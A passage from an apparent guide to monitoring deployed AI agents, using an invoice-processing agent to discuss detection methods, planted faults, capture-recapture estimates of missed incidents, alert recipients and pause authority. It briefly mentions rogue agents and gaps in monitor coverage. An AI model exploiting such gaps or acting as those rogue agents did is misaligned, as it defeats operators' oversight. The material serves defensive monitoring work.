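| Checks on affected systems | Good | Good | Good | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| Anomaly detection on single runs | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good | Poor |
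| Anomaly detection on running totals (CUSUM) | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Comparison with a baseline | Poor | Good | Good | Fair | Poor | Good |
| Complaints | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor |

Harm involving bank details is rare and occurs inside the operator's systems, so a check on the affected system is a suitable method. Overload also occurs inside those systems, but it can be sudden or gradual. A limit on queries per run would catch a sudden surge, and a running total of queries would catch a slow rise with each new version of the agent.

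No method is rated good for detecting harm outside the operator's systems. Messages to the wrong company are partly an exception, because the manufacturer can see them on its own email server before they leave. For an agent that fills in strangers' web forms, the operator will probably need to combine several methods rated fair or limit what the agent may send.

### Measuring recall with planted faults

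The recall figures in the invoice example are guesses until someone tests them. Planting faults can test the recall of any signal, not only a log monitor's. Engineers have long done this in ordinary software, where it is called "fault injection" or "chaos engineering", but Huo and colleagues report that agent frameworks rarely support it. They cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests covered qualities such as security, performance and resilience.

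The manufacturer could create fictional suppliers whose bank accounts belong to the company itself. Each month, someone outside the monitoring team would use the agent's credential to change a few of their bank details and keep a sealed list of the changes. If a change goes unnoticed, a small payment moves between the company's accounts and nobody loses money. Because the changes pass through the real process, the test covers everyone who has to act on an alert as well as the software. It also measures detection delay, which a test on stored logs cannot.

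Planted faults also give an estimate of how many real ones remain. Suppose the company plants 20 wrong bank details and its staff find 16, a recall of 80%. If they also find 24 real errors over the same period, the real total is about 24 / 0.8 = 30, so they missed about six. But with only 20 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 58% to 92%, so the real total could be between about 26 and 41.

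The estimate also assumes that the planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. Suppose ten of the 20 were obvious, such as an account in another country, and staff found all ten. The other ten involved suppliers with similar names, and staff found six. If nearly all the real errors are that subtle, recall is closer to 60%, and the total is about 40 instead of 30. The company should report recall separately for each kind of fault and copy the planted faults from real incidents where it can.

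Controls that worked at launch can stop working, so teams have to keep planting test cases. OpenAI is adding automated probers that regularly test whether its controls still work as intended.

### Estimating what every channel missed

Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two searches. Ecologists use it to count animals by marking the ones they catch, releasing them, and checking what share of a second catch is marked.

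Suppose the manufacturer's log review finds 30 incidents in a year, complaints reveal 20, and six incidents appear in both. Log review found six of the 20 incidents that complaints revealed, which suggests that it finds 30% of incidents in general. Its 30 incidents would then be 30% of the total:

estimated total = (found by log review × found by complaints) / found by both = 30 × 20 / 6 = 100

The two channels together found 44 different incidents (30 + 20 − 6), so about 56 remain undetected. This estimate relies on only six incidents that both channels found. The 95% interval for log review's recall runs from about 15% to 52%, so the total could be from about 58 to 206.

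The formula assumes that an incident that turns up in one channel is no more likely than any other to turn up in the other. This is often false, because a large missing payment is conspicuous both to a reviewer and to the supplier. Suppose the true total is 220, made up of 20 conspicuous incidents and 200 quiet ones:

| | Conspicuous | Quiet | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 20 | 200 | 220 |
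| Found by log review | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Found by complaints | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Found by both | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Estimated total | 20 | 200 | 100 |

The company sees the same 30, 20 and 6 as before and estimates 100, less than half the true number. Applying the formula separately to each group gives the right answer here, but the estimate for quiet incidents depends on a single overlapping case. If that case had gone unmatched, the formula would have required dividing by zero.

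Dependence can also bias the estimate upwards. If log review finds a wrong account and staff correct it before the supplier notices, the supplier never complains. The overlap shrinks, and if it fell from six to three, the estimate would double to 200. Failing to match a complaint to a log entry for the same incident has the same effect.

Some dependence comes from the operator's own procedures. A company that searches its logs after every complaint will find many incidents in both channels, which makes the estimate too low. For this calculation, it should count an incident as found by log review only if the review found it without help from a complaint. Even then, the estimate leaves out harms that neither channel could find, such as an agent reading a confidential file without changing it.

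Criminologists call offences that never enter the records the "dark figure" of crime, and *Deviant Machines* (2026) applies the idea to AI incidents. In two cases OpenAI reported, its monitors covered only 20% of the samples in the runs concerned, so they could have found at most about a fifth of similar behaviour spread evenly across those runs. After the intrusion at Hugging Face, the company's first automated scan found a quarter of the exposed secrets it later recovered by repeating the attacker's decoding. Transluce, an independent research group, collected data that moved the earliest known activity by rogue agents back to March 2026, and possibly to November 2025. An operator that publishes an incident count should also publish an estimate of how many incidents it missed.

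### Who gets the alert and who may stop the agent

In the value formula, the chance of detection includes the chance that a person responds. Each alert therefore needs a named recipient, a deadline, someone with the authority to stop the agent, and a default action if nobody responds.

OpenAI has an unusually specific set of rules for its internal training and testing. It aims for its monitors to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and the people paged are allowed to end the experiment themselves.

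The most important part of the 30-minute rule is that staff pause the activity by default if they are still unsure when the time is up. The automatic shutdown that OpenAI is building would apply the same default when nobody answers.

Thirty minutes is still too long for some harms. If notification takes the full 30 minutes and the decision takes another 30, an agent could act for an hour. Knight Capital lost $440 million in less than that. The invoice agent's operator can set its own limits according to how quickly each harm becomes permanent:

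| Alert | Recipient | Who may stop the action | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment due to a changed account with the wrong name | Payments clerk | The clerk | The payment stays on hold |
| Message addressed to a company not on the invoice | Accounts team | Any member of the team | The message stays unsent |
| One run exceeds its query limit | On-call engineer | The engineer or the warehouse manager | Software pauses the run after ten minutes |

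The warehouse manager is on the list because overload hurts warehouse staff first. People whose targets depend on how many invoices the agent processes should not be the only ones able to stop it.

A pause usually costs much less than the harm. If stopping the invoice agent costs $300 in delayed work and could prevent a $20,000 loss, the pause is worthwhile whenever the alert has more than a 1.5% chance of being real. An alert with 5% precision therefore justifies a pause, but a detector whose alerts are real only 0.18% of the time should send them to a reviewer instead.

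Pan and colleagues recommend a response that increases with the severity of the alert, from extra logging through pausing, human confirmation and blocking the action to isolating the system. Stopping the agent can itself cause harm, which the four prompts from STPA help to find. Staff may fail to pause the agent, pause it halfway through a batch so that it pays some suppliers twice on restart, pause it too late, or restart it before anyone has found the cause. The operator should therefore decide in advance what happens to unfinished work and who may approve a restart. OpenAI's plan covers approving restoration and who decides when to notify affected parties.

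Sidhu and colleagues propose that operators also set a target for detection time, set a rule for what happens when they miss it, and write down how many false alarms and missed incidents they will tolerate. They would let operators suppress duplicate alerts, but only under rules that others can audit and that never hide severe alerts or new types of anomaly. They also recommend recalibrating thresholds after every major change to the system.

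### A few reliable signals or a wide collection

The main reason to choose a few reliable signals is that people's attention is limited. If each signal raises two false alarms a day and each alarm takes five minutes to dismiss, five signals take up 50 minutes of someone's day. Fifty signals would take more than eight hours, and a real alert would arrive among about a hundred false ones. With a short list, the operator can also give every signal an owner and test it regularly with planted faults. The operator also needs to store less personal data about people like Reid, who never agreed to this.

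The case for collecting widely is that nobody can list every harm in advance. Sidhu and colleagues point out that operators may not know beforehand which measurements they will need to judge an incident's severity. The manufacturer might learn next year that its agent has been copying suppliers' contracts into a public translation service. It could find out whose contracts leaked and tell those suppliers if it had kept records of outgoing traffic, but not if it had recorded only bank changes, recipients and query counts.

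Collecting a wide range of data can also leave an operator with more than it can use. According to *Deviant Machines*, OpenAI has said that reviewing petabytes of agent logs will take months. An index of which outside systems each run contacted would make such a review much faster.

The operator can resolve much of the disagreement by treating alerts and records separately. Every alert interrupts someone, but a record takes up nobody's time until someone searches it. The manufacturer could have three or four alerts, each with an owner, and a much broader log, with restricted access, that staff search on a schedule. When a search finds a new kind of harm, the company can add an alert for it.

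Deciding when to remove an alert is harder. An alert that has never gone off may be broken, or the harm it is meant to detect may not have happened yet. The company can test the alert by planting a fault that should trigger it. If the alert works, the company should keep it for as long as the harm it could prevent justifies the cost.
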